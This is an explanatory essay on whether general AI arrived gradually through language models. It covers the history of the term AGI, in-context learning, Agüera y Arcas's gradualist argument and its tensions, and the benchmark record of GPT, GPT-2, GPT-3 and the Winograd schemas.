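# Did general AI arrive gradually? In-context learning, language models and the dispute over an AGI threshold

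## What do "general", "in-context learning" and "gradual" mean in this question?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do, in contrast to a system made for a single job. According to *AGI*, a briefing from the AI-testing group METR, the most common of the competing definitions is human-level ability or better across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Language models, programs that continue a text by predicting what comes next, now do a very wide range of such tasks, and researchers disagree about what that means for the arrival of AGI. The gradual view is that general AI arrived by degrees through these models, with no single moment of arrival. The threshold view is that a system becomes AGI at a definite level of ability, which it has either reached or not.

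People on both sides often use the same words to mean different things. "General" can mean that a system handles many kinds of task, or that it handles them well. "Gradual" can describe change during the training of one model, across a family of models of different sizes, or over a period of years.

### Narrow and general systems

Until recently, nearly every working AI system was narrow. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 but could do nothing else, because its engineers had programmed it specifically for chess. A face recogniser instead learns from examples. Its makers show a neural network many labelled photographs and adjust it until it can match a new photograph to the right person. Like Deep Blue, it can do only one task. A user has no way to ask either system for something else, such as a summary of a letter.

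*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines narrow AI as covering a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general AI as covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A narrow system can still be highly capable. The paper classes AlphaFold as "superhuman" narrow AI because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence better than the world's top scientists can. A narrow system can also do more than one task, so AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, counts as narrow too.

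The phrase "artificial general intelligence" is older than any system that might qualify. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. Gubrud feared a military system that could run without people, from the mines and factories to the planning of battles, and wanted a term for the software that would replace them. The paper defines such software as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. They need not copy the brain or be conscious.

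The term did not spread from there. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too edgy because narrow AI is real AI in its own sense, as he explained in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-authored, dates the suggestion to 2001 and adds that he did not know of Gubrud's paper.

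In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for passing over the rival term "strong AI". Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the makers of Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. "General" also recalled the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel still had a reservation about the word, that "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general". Every system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, and generality is a matter of degree.

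### From predicting text to doing tasks

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters). OpenAI's GPT-3, presented in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The cat sat on the", a good model gives "mat" a high probability, "floor" a lower one and "of" almost none.

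Training consists of predicting the next token an enormous number of times. At each position in a passage, the training program looks up the probability, p, that the model gave to the token that came next, and computes the loss, −log p. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the average loss over many positions. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text. Researchers call this first and largest stage of training pretraining. Some pretrained models instead fill in hidden words in the middle of a text, as *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) describes, but the dispute over gradual arrival concerns models that predict the next token.

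A pretrained model was at first only raw material. To get a translator or a question-answerer out of it, engineers did a second round of training, called fine-tuning, on labelled examples of that one task. This changed the weights, and it typically took thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, objected that someone has to collect a new dataset for every new task, while a person can often manage with a sentence of instruction or a couple of examples. Their alternative was to put the task into the prompt, the text that a user gives the model to continue. For example:

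```
sea → mer
bread → pain
house → maison
dog →
```

A capable model will continue this prompt with "chien", the most likely next word, even though the prompt doesn't mention French or translation. This is in-context learning, which means doing a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. The effect lasts only as long as the prompt does. If a second prompt paired countries with their capitals, the same model, with the same weights, would continue it with the name of a capital.

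The three worked pairs make this a few-shot prompt. A prompt with one pair is one-shot, and a prompt with only an instruction, such as "Translate into French: dog", is zero-shot. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens the model could take in at once. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

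"Learning" may not be the right word, because Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a task afresh from the prompt or recognises one it saw in pretraining. In the translation example, the model probably relies mostly on recognition, since "chien" cannot be deduced from the other three pairs, which can only show what sort of answer to give. How a network does either is a separate question.

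The term has a second, more technical meaning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use it to mean that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than tokens near the start, because it has more context to use. They measure this by subtracting the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts, so a more negative number means more in-context learning. This measure doesn't require choosing tasks, but a good score doesn't show which tasks, if any, the model can do. Below, "in-context learning" has the first meaning unless otherwise noted.

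The models most people have used are chat models, which developers usually train further after pretraining, partly on human judgements of their answers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) attributes much of the improvement in zero-shot use to this later stage. So text prediction alone may not fully explain how a modern chatbot follows an instruction without examples.

### Generality and performance

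Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can attempt with some competence. Performance is how well the system does a given task, usually compared with people. Either can increase without the other, as two invented systems show.

Gambit plays chess. Its first version beats half the members of an ordinary chess club, and after three years of work it beats every human alive. It plays much better but is no more general, because it still does only one task. Clerk does office work. Its first version drafts letters and sorts invoices about as well as a new recruit on the first day. The later version also translates, plans journeys, writes small programs and does some two hundred other things, each at that same level. Clerk has become far more general without getting better at any one task.

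Real systems change in both ways at once, and the two are harder to separate than the example suggests. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, so the count depends on the target. Clerk can do about two hundred tasks at a beginner's level and none at the level of a median professional. If its makers improved it at all of those tasks until it passed the median professional, without adding new ones, its generality measured against the professional target would jump from zero to about two hundred, while its generality in the looser sense would stay the same.

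Measuring performance also requires choosing which people to compare a system with. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues prefer a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A contract drafted by a system might be rated excellent by comparison with that sample's work but poor by comparison with a lawyer's.

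Researchers also disagree about whether generality comes in degrees. Morris and colleagues sort AI systems into six levels of performance but only two categories of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), instead use five levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares the two schemes, explains that these levels depend on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters. The choice of scheme affects how we date the arrival of general AI. With two categories, a system that goes from narrow to general must cross over at some point, however slowly its abilities grew. With five levels there are up to four crossings, and a continuous measure has none unless someone sets a threshold.

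### Three scales on which a change can be gradual

A change is gradual or sudden only in relation to something else that is moving, and in this dispute there are three candidates.

Engineers save copies of a single model during training and test each one. Measured over **training time**, an ability arrives suddenly if it is nearly absent in one copy and nearly complete in another saved shortly afterwards.

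**Model size or training compute.** Here researchers compare finished models. Brown and colleagues trained eight, with 125 million to 175 billion weights, and gave them the same tests. Other comparisons use training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, which grows with both the number of weights and the quantity of text. A "jump" on either scale is a difference between separate models, such as those with 13 billion and 175 billion weights, rather than a change in one model during training.

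The **calendar time** scale compares the best models available from year to year. It includes every change between releases, such as size, data, training methods and the decision when to publish.

A change can be sudden on one of these scales and smooth on another. Olsson and colleagues found that language models acquire most of their in-context learning, in the technical sense of better prediction late in a text, during a short window early in training. Developers release models only after training ends, so users never encounter a model in that window. The sudden change therefore need not show up over calendar time or in a comparison of finished models.

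A change can also be gradual with respect to model size but abrupt in time, or the reverse. Brown and colleagues list language models that grew from 100 million weights in 2018 to 17 billion in 2020, with four sizes in between, before GPT-3 reached 175 billion the same year. Suppose a test score rises by one point with every tenfold increase in size. Plotted against size, on the usual axis where each tenfold increase takes up the same space, the score forms a straight line. Plotted against time, it jumps a whole point on the day GPT-3 appears. Conversely, an ability that emerges only between 10 and 20 billion weights would look abrupt when plotted against size, but gradual over time if developers spent two years covering that range and released a slightly larger model every few months.

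How gradual progress looks also depends on whether one plots a single skill or an average of many. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare this to weather, where a single day can differ greatly from the seasonal average. If a hundred skills each switch on abruptly, at evenly spaced times, their average rises in steps of one percentage point, small enough to look smooth. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) reports a similar pattern within training, where the overall loss curve conceals many separate breakthroughs. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain in a similar way why loss falls smoothly as models grow. They propose that a network gains knowledge and skills in discrete chunks, the most frequently used first, and that if the frequencies of use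 follow a power law, the total loss does too.

Conversely, sparse measurement can make a gradual change look sudden. If researchers test only five models across an enormous range of sizes, none may fall on the steep part of a continuous curve, and the plot will show low scores, then high ones, with nothing between. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) criticizes earlier reports of sudden abilities for this reason, and finds smooth S-shaped curves for several of the same tasks when many more models are included.

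## What is the claim that general AI arrived gradually, and how is it argued?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who leads the company's Paradigms of Intelligence research team, has made the most developed case for the gradual view. He has argued it since 2023 in magazine essays, interviews and a 600-page book. He holds that AI stopped being narrow when developers began training models on text in general instead of on chosen tasks. In his view, the first such models were general but poor, later ones have steadily improved, and most people missed the arrival of AGI because there was no event to notice.

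### From a phone keyboard to LaMDA

In 2015 his team began working on next-word prediction for Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, which shows likely next words above the keys. His book *What Is Intelligence?*, which Antikythera and MIT Press published in 2025, opens with this work. At the time, researchers called text prediction "AI complete", meaning that doing it properly would require solving AGI. A model needs facts and arithmetic to finish the sentence "In stacked pennies, the height of Mount Kilimanjaro is". In another of the book's examples, Jen has stayed indoors for days since her dog died, and a model has to work out what her friends think she is feeling to predict what they decide to do. Any written test can also be turned into next-word prediction if the model picks the multiple-choice answer it gives the highest probability. So next-word prediction, which looks like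 a single narrow task, contains every task a person can do at a keyboard.

The argument shows that a perfect text predictor would have to be extremely capable, but not that training a real, imperfect one would produce those capabilities. Most words in ordinary text are easy to predict. A few lines of code can learn to complete "Once upon a", and a mediocre model predicts enough of the easy words to speed up typing. Agüera y Arcas writes that he and most other AI researchers expected reasoning and common sense to require something extra in the code.

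Blaise Agüera y Arcas changed his mind because of LaMDA, Google's 2021 chat model. It was also a next-word predictor, but it was much larger than anything that fits on a phone and was trained on a huge body of internet text. In an early 2026 interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he called LaMDA and its predecessor, Meena, "really dumb" compared with current models. Yet they could already write a short working program that was not in their training data, analyse a short poem, and explain why a joke was funny. They could also learn in context, so a user could define a new term and ask the model to apply it. After seeing this, he thought the rest was "just a matter of more scale and a matter of tweaking", with no further qualitative jump needed.

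This is one expert's recollection of his own conversations, without success rates, so it is better evidence of what LaMDA could sometimes do than of how reliably it did it. Hindsight may also have made his account more clear-cut. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Agüera y Arcas (2022) described language models as a major advance "toward the goal" of human-like AGI. This suggests that he did not yet think they had reached it, unless by "human-like" he meant more than generality.

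### In-context learning as the mark of generality

In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in the *Noema* essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that models such as ChatGPT had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They describe five ways in which these models are general. The models cover any topic that people have written about online, and they perform many tasks, from summarizing to customer service. They can work with images and sound as well as text, and they converse in dozens of languages. The fifth way is "instructability", their term for in-context learning.

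Instructability matters most to the argument. Engineers could in principle match the other four with a very large narrow system by training it separately for each topic, task, medium and language. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that such a system would still be narrow, however many tasks it did, because it could do only what its engineers had thought of. In-context learning removes that limit, which is why they call it an "especially meaningful meta-task". In one of their examples, a model can handle a request for "equiantonyms", a made-up word for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take", even if no engineer planned for it.

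Their idea of generality therefore differs slightly from breadth alone. Clerk, the imaginary office system that does two hundred tasks, would be narrow on their account if its makers had trained it for each task, and general if it had learned them from instructions.

Agüera y Arcas argues that models became able to follow instructions because they were trained without a specified task. Researchers call this unsupervised training, and next-token prediction on raw text is the main example. In a 2025 interview, Hindustan Times' *Google's Blaise Aguera y Arcas*, he contrasted it with the training of face and speech recognisers and said that by adopting it "we got rid of the narrow". A chapter of his book, Antikythera's *Generality*, gives an example from audio. In 2022, a Google team trained a model called AudioLM to predict sound, using about seven years' worth of speech from YouTube videos,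 with no transcripts and no later fine-tuning. Agüera y Arcas asked it aloud, "What's your favorite sport?", and generated three replies. All were sensible answers in children's voices, such as "I like baseball!" He thinks the voices were children's because people mostly ask children this question. AudioLM had learned to answer questions without anyone training it to, though its replies were likely continuations of the recording rather than attempts to be helpful.

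Some of his other evidence bears less directly on in-context learning. As an example of learning from the prompt, he told Hindustan Times about an experiment with the New Testament in a language with little written material, after which a model could converse in that language reasonably well. The Antikythera chapter describes a similar experiment, but there the researchers continued the model's pretraining on the New Testament. Continued pretraining changes the model's weights, so this experiment shows a different kind of efficient learning from in-context learning.

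Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admit that the 2023 models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes. They regard these as performance flaws that don't make the models less general, and compare the models with the 1945 computer ENIAC. ENIAC was slow and unreliable and had little memory, but users could program it with loops and conditional instructions, unlike earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer. People now recognize it as the first general-purpose electronic computer, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect that in a few decades people will recognize the 2023 models as the first AGI.

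Other models are already candidates for that title. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that people may look back on GPT-6 Astra as the point when AGI was created, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Future opinion can't settle the matter for us unless we know what it will be based on. Opinion about ENIAC is based on its programmability.

### Goalposts and time travellers

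Agüera y Arcas, who holds that AGI is already here, argues that most researchers deny it because they keep changing the test. His book's example is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. Each item is a pair of almost identical sentences in which one changed word alters what a pronoun refers to. In "The jug would not fit in the cupboard because it was too big", "it" means the jug. If "big" becomes "small", "it" means the cupboard. Grammar doesn't show which is meant, so the test seemed to require common sense. Language models were beating it decisively by 2019. In a passage that Hindustan Times quotes, he writes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of AGI and that since then "we have simply been moving the goalposts".

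Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2023), who reviewed the history of the challenge, confirm that several systems built on large pretrained language models passed 90% accuracy by 2019. But researchers had fine-tuned those systems on problems of this kind, which weakens the example, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider training a model for one chosen task the mark of narrow AI. The scores show that pretraining helped, but not whether a 2019 model could have passed without fine-tuning.

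Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also suggest an innocent reason to move the goalposts. If a system trained specially for a test of common sense can pass it, the test measures common sense less well than its designer hoped, and a better one is needed. They accept this reasoning for professional exams, because a person who passes a law exam can usually do much else that lawyers do, while a model that passes may have been tuned to the types of question on the exam.

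A second argument about goalposts is based on what people would have said before they had any reason to move them. In their 2025 essay *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, believe that an AI researcher from 2002 who tried any current language model would say "without hesitation" that AGI had arrived. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind has asked what a researcher from only seven years before his own remarks would have said. The novelist Robin Sloan reached a similar conclusion more directly in January 2026, arguing that "general" was always the important word in "artificial general intelligence" and that language models plainly are general.

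The thought experiment has some force, because Goertzel and Legg did choose the term to contrast with narrow systems like Deep Blue. But Agüera y Arcas himself has warned against immediate verdicts of this kind. In 2023 he and Norvig described a "Chauncey Gardiner effect", in which people assume that fluent, grammatical replies come from an intelligent source. The name comes from a film character whom everyone takes seriously because of his appearance. A visitor from 2002 would have had no practice in resisting that assumption, and might give a different answer after a month of work with the model than after an evening. Breadth also wasn't the standard for every early user of the term. Gubrud wanted it for software that could replace people throughout industry and war.

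### The argument in steps

The argument has six premises, pieced together here from the essays, the book and the interviews because Agüera y Arcas has not set it out formally. Some of the premises are about what words mean, and others are about what happened.

1. Whether a system is intelligent depends on what it can do, not on how it works or whether it is conscious. (Meaning)
2. A system is general if it can do, with some competence, an open-ended range of cognitive tasks, including tasks its makers never chose. (Meaning)
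3. It does not have to reach human level at those tasks. (Meaning)
4. Models trained to predict text can do an open-ended range of tasks that users describe or demonstrate in a prompt. (Empirical)
5. The first of these models did such tasks badly and later ones did them better, by small steps, none of them decisive. (Empirical)
6. If competence grew by small steps, and nothing singles out one step as the first that was enough, there was no moment of arrival. (Meaning)

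Therefore general AI already exists, and it came without a moment of arrival.

The first four premises support the claim that general AI exists, and the last two support the claim that it had no moment of arrival. Neither claim implies the other. Someone could believe that AGI exists and that it arrived on a particular day, or that progress has been smooth but has not yet reached AGI.

Agüera y Arcas and Manyika defend premise 1 by appealing to function. A bird's wing and a plane's wing are made of different materials and work differently, but both are wings because they do the same job. Some critics reject this argument, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who says that language models have no idea what they are saying, however well they say it. The book's theory, which equates intelligence with prediction, cannot settle the disagreement by definition. Agüera y Arcas writes in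 the Antikythera text that his definitions differ from others in the literature, and that he did not design them to decide cases such as whether chatbots are intelligent.

The argument depends most on premise 3, because the most common definition of AGI requires human-level ability. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika reply that evaluators used to compare a model with any ordinary person but now compare it with the best person in each field. By that standard, no individual human is generally intelligent. They also object to economic tests, such as whether an AI can make a million dollars, because most people would fail those too.

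This is a good reply to anyone who requires a system to match every expert. It does not answer the lower standard of Burnell and colleagues, which compares a system with a sample of ordinary adults. A typical adult meets that standard more or less by definition. The models Agüera y Arcas was considering when he wrote the book did not. He concedes there that they could not yet perform at the median human level on every test and still failed some planning and reasoning tasks that most people find easy. In the Poggio Lab interview he adds that models lack long-term memory, and that letting them take in longer prompts has not provided it. He thinks researchers can probably fix this. But people who learn a job still know it days later, and someone who counts lasting learning as part of general intelligence will regard its absence as more than a performance fault.

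The empirical evidence for premise 5 is incomplete. Agüera y Arcas told Hindustan Times that there was a steady ramp from LaMDA in 2021 to today's far more capable models, with no flip from "not AGI" to "AGI". But he also considers LaMDA already general. Generality could therefore have arrived suddenly in 2021 and models improved steadily afterward, just as computers have improved steadily since 1945 even if ENIAC was the first. To show that generality came by degrees, he would need evidence from earlier models, in which the ability to do tasks from a prompt grew from almost nothing.

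The 2023 essay takes one further argument for continuity from Schaeffer and colleagues, which is that abilities may seem to jump as models grow only because the scoring is all-or-nothing. That argument is about model size, so even if it is right, it doesn't show how capability rose from year to year.

### A threshold in a theory without thresholds

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also appear to contradict themselves. They write that frontier models crossed a threshold that earlier AI never managed, and that there is a "meaningful discontinuity" between narrow and general intelligence. Later in the same essay, they say that general intelligence is continuous when measured properly. The tension remains in the newspaper interview, where Agüera y Arcas dates generality to "the moment we began to train" models without supervision, but also says there was no such moment. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika doubt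 that there is any threshold to AGI, then add that "if there is, we may have already crossed it".

On a charitable reading, the two statements are about different things. The kind of training changed abruptly, because a developer either specifies a task or doesn't, while competence rose gradually. This fits the essay's wording quite well, since the passage on discontinuity is about systems that engineers train explicitly for a predetermined set of tasks, and the passage on continuity is about test scores.

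It fits the history less well, because Gboard's predictor also learned from ordinary text, as did much older programs that count which words follow which. If the switch to unsupervised prediction had made AI general, AI would have been general by 2015, and Agüera y Arcas says emphatically that it was not. He attributes the difference between those models and LaMDA to scale. He told the Poggio Lab that the transformer, the network design that LaMDA and its successors use, has no "magic key" in it, and that other designs would work too, if less efficiently. Scale is a quantity, so on his own account a narrow predictor and a general one may differ only in degree.

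The discontinuity makes more sense as a difference in what users can ask for. A vending machine has a fixed set of buttons, and adding more will never let it take an order for something that isn't on the menu, as a cook can. Deep Blue is limited like the vending machine, while LaMDA can take new requests like the cook, though it may handle them badly. This difference in kind still doesn't produce a moment of arrival, because any text predictor, even the one in Gboard, accepts any request, and predictors differ in how often they succeed. Suppose that testers invent a hundred new tasks and try them on five successive models, which succeed at 1, 5, 20, 50 and 80 of them. The first is hardly a general intelligence and the last has a good claim to be one, but we can't tell from the scores where the change happened.

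ENIAC differs from language models because a computer's designers either include conditional instructions or leave them out, so there is a first machine that has them. The comparison helps Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that a crude system can be general, but it is a poor model for an arrival that nobody can date.

Read this way, the argument is consistent, but anyone who makes it concedes a good deal to the threshold view. They accept that narrow and general systems differ in kind and that there are clear cases of both, so the change must have happened somewhere between them. The remaining dispute is over how long it took. Agüera y Arcas's own markers, the Winograd results and LaMDA, are only about two years apart, and a threshold theorist could accept both and call that a fairly sharp arrival.

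It also leaves room for a threshold at a higher level. A child grows smoothly, but there is still a day when she is first tall enough for a fairground ride, and the height limit is there for a reason, perhaps because the harness doesn't hold anyone shorter. To rule out a threshold for AGI, Agüera y Arcas would also have to show that no level on the smooth curve is important enough to be one. His case against the million-dollar test covers only one rather weak candidate. Gubrud's threshold, the replacement of people, is much harder to dismiss as arbitrary.

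Agüera y Arcas's more recent work may leave room for such a line. The published summary of a September 2026 essay, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), places AGI in the future, saying it "may arrive" through societies of AI agents that can do more together than any single model. If AGI is already here, the term must have a more demanding sense there.

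## When did text predictors begin to do tasks they were not trained for?

Before Google built LaMDA, OpenAI trained three language models of increasing size: GPT in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI published their scores on many tasks. Those scores are better evidence than memories of LaMDA about whether the ability to do tasks without training for them grew from almost nothing or appeared in a single model.

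### GPT, 2018

In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a model of 117 million weights to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. They intended to fine-tune it, and after fine-tuning it set records on 9 of 12 test sets. They suspected that pretraining helped so much because the model had learned some of the tasks just by predicting text, so they tested it on four of them before any fine-tuning.

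Instead of giving the model instructions, the researchers turned each task into a comparison of probabilities. To classify a review, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model thought "positive" or "negative" more likely to follow. To judge whether a sentence was grammatical, they averaged the log-probabilities of its tokens and accepted the sentence if the average passed a cut-off. For exam questions, they took the answer with the highest average. For pronoun puzzles, they replaced the pronoun with each candidate and compared how well the model predicted the rest. With the sentence about the jug that would not fit in the cupboard, this means comparing

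log P("was too big" | "… because the jug") with log P("was too big" | "… because the cupboard"),

each divided by the number of tokens, and choosing the larger.

Performance on the four tasks rose steadily during pretraining, which supports the suspicion. But this is weak evidence of generality, because a researcher had to devise a new scoring method for each task.

### GPT-2, 2019

A year later, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) specified the task in the text itself. A system for one task estimates p(output | input), the probability of an output given an input. A general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), and ordinary language can express the task, the input and the output. Web pages already contain such sequences. In one, a speaker complains about the word "perfume" and says the French word, "parfum", is better, so a model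 that predicts this page well has to predict a translation.

Researchers at OpenAI collected about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted, and trained four models on them. The largest, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion weights. They tested it without fine-tuning, and the results ranged from respectable to very poor.

- **Reading comprehension.** On CoQA, a set of conversations about short passages, GPT-2 scored 55 on F1, a measure of how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. People score 89. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained on the test's 127,000 examples. But it often used simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage.
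- **Translation.** On BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-2 scored 5 from English to French, slightly worse than replacing each word from a dictionary. From French to English it scored 11.5, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without paired translations. Even this surprised the researchers, who had filtered out non-English pages and found only 10 megabytes of French left in the data.
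- **Summarisation.** To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article. On an average of three overlap measures, the summaries scored 21.4, and three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0. GPT-2 often got details wrong, such as how many cars had crashed.
- **General knowledge.** GPT-2 answered 4.1% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Giving the commonest answer to each type of question would have got 1%. Alec Radford tried 100 of the questions himself and got 14 right, or 17 by his own more generous count.

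GPT-2's summaries were bad, but they contain the clearest sign that it responded to a request. When the researchers removed "TL;DR:" from the prompt, the score fell by 6.4 points, to well below that of random sentences. The translation and knowledge tests used prompts with worked examples, so they would now be called few-shot tests, although Radford and colleagues called all their results zero-shot. They wrote that GPT-2's zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able".

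### The Winograd schemas and WinoGrande

The Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that Agüera y Arcas uses to date the arrival of AGI, provide a longer record that includes models not fine-tuned for them. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Kocijan and colleagues, collects the scores. In the only competition, held in 2016 with a similar set of pronoun problems, the best of six systems got 58%. On the main set of 273 sentences, where guessing gets 50%, a language model without fine-tuning reached 63.7% in 2018. GPT-2 reached 70.7% in 2019, and GPT-3 reached 88.3% in 2020 from a zero-shot prompt. People score between 92% and 96% in most studies. An untuned model therefore came close to passing only in 2020, a year after fine-tuned models had succeeded.

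GPT-3's score may be slightly inflated. Brown and colleagues found 132 of the schemas in its training data, though in a different format, and its accuracy was 2.6% lower on the sentences they could confirm were not in that data.

A deeper problem with the fine-tuned scores is that a system may solve the schemas without the common sense Levesque meant them to test. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, one of the challenge's organisers, that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of puzzle without solving the problem of understanding. Later researchers found that word association could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" has to be repaired. People write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees, so a program can choose the roof from that association alone.

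Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande in 2019 to remove such shortcuts. They paid online workers to write about 44,000 sentences, then trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the collection, using only a language model's numerical summary of each sentence. They discarded sentences that more than three quarters of the classifiers got right, since these probably contained some giveaway, and kept about 12,000.

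A fine-tuned model scored 79.1% on WinoGrande at the start, and another passed 91% by 2021, against 94% for people. Fine-tuning on WinoGrande's sentences also helped the first system to reach 90.1% on the original challenge's schemas. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and another of the challenge's organisers, think that neither test measured common sense. They found that many WinoGrande sentences still had giveaways. In one, the reader must decide whether the tables or the tablecloths were square, just after reading about "round tables" and a "square tablecloth".

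Scores from models that were not fine-tuned are more useful for judging generality, because nobody had trained GPT-2 or GPT-3 to do the puzzle. On WinoGrande, GPT-3 scored 70.2% with no examples in the prompt and 77.7% with 50, close to the first fine-tuned result.

### GPT-3, 2020

Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's general design but made it much larger. They trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, so the differences between them come mainly from size. Averaged over 42 tests scored by accuracy, zero-shot performance rose steadily with size and few-shot performance rose faster. They warned that this average is not a rigorous measure because it mixes very different tests. Scores on SuperGLUE, a standard collection of eight language-understanding tests, follow the same pattern.

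| Weights | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot (32 examples per test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 40.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| 350 million | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.2 |
| 760 million | 46.8 | 56.7 | 56.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 49.6 | 57.8 | 60.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 50.1 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 52.3 | 59.7 | 63.6 |
| 13 billion | 54.4 | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| 175 billion | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 |

The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores grows from 9.6 points in the smallest model to 15 in the largest. Part of this gap comes from one of the eight tests, WiC, on which every model scored zero without examples. Random guessing would score 50%, so the models were probably not answering in the right format. If they had scored 50% on WiC, each zero-shot average would be about 6 points higher, and the gap would grow from about 3 points to about 9.

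The comparison is cleaner on WinoGrande, where 50 examples changed the scores of the five models with up to 2.7 billion weights by less than a point but raised GPT-3's by 7.5 points. Examples can even lower a small model's score, as they did on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. GPT-2 had often lost marks there by continuing the sentence instead of ending it, and its developers wrote a filter by hand to prevent this. Brown and colleagues instead showed their models examples with a blank at the end and one word to fill it. GPT-3 picked up the format and its score rose from 76.2% to 86.4%, while the smallest model's score fell by about 20 points.

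Models of different sizes differed most sharply in arithmetic. After seeing some worked examples, they had to give the exact answer to questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?"

| Problem | 13 billion weights | 175 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about half | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | about half | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94.2% |
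| Four-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29.2% |
| One-digit sums in two steps, such as 9 × (7 + 5) | under 10% | 21.3% |

Memorised answers can't explain much of GPT-3's success at arithmetic. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17. They also searched for 2,000 subtractions and found 2. GPT-3 made mistakes typical of someone doing the sum, such as forgetting to carry a one. Even so, its accuracy fell quickly with each extra digit, so it had not learned a method that worked reliably for numbers of any length.

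Brown and colleagues also invented tasks that were unlikely to be on the web. In one, they inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked for the original. GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time from an instruction alone, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. This is some of the paper's best evidence that a model could learn from its prompt, because GPT-3 could hardly do the task without examples. The researchers also defined made-up words and asked for sentences using them. When they defined "screeg" as swinging a sword at something, GPT-3 wrote about people who "screeghed at each other", which is slightly awkward but has a plausible past tense.

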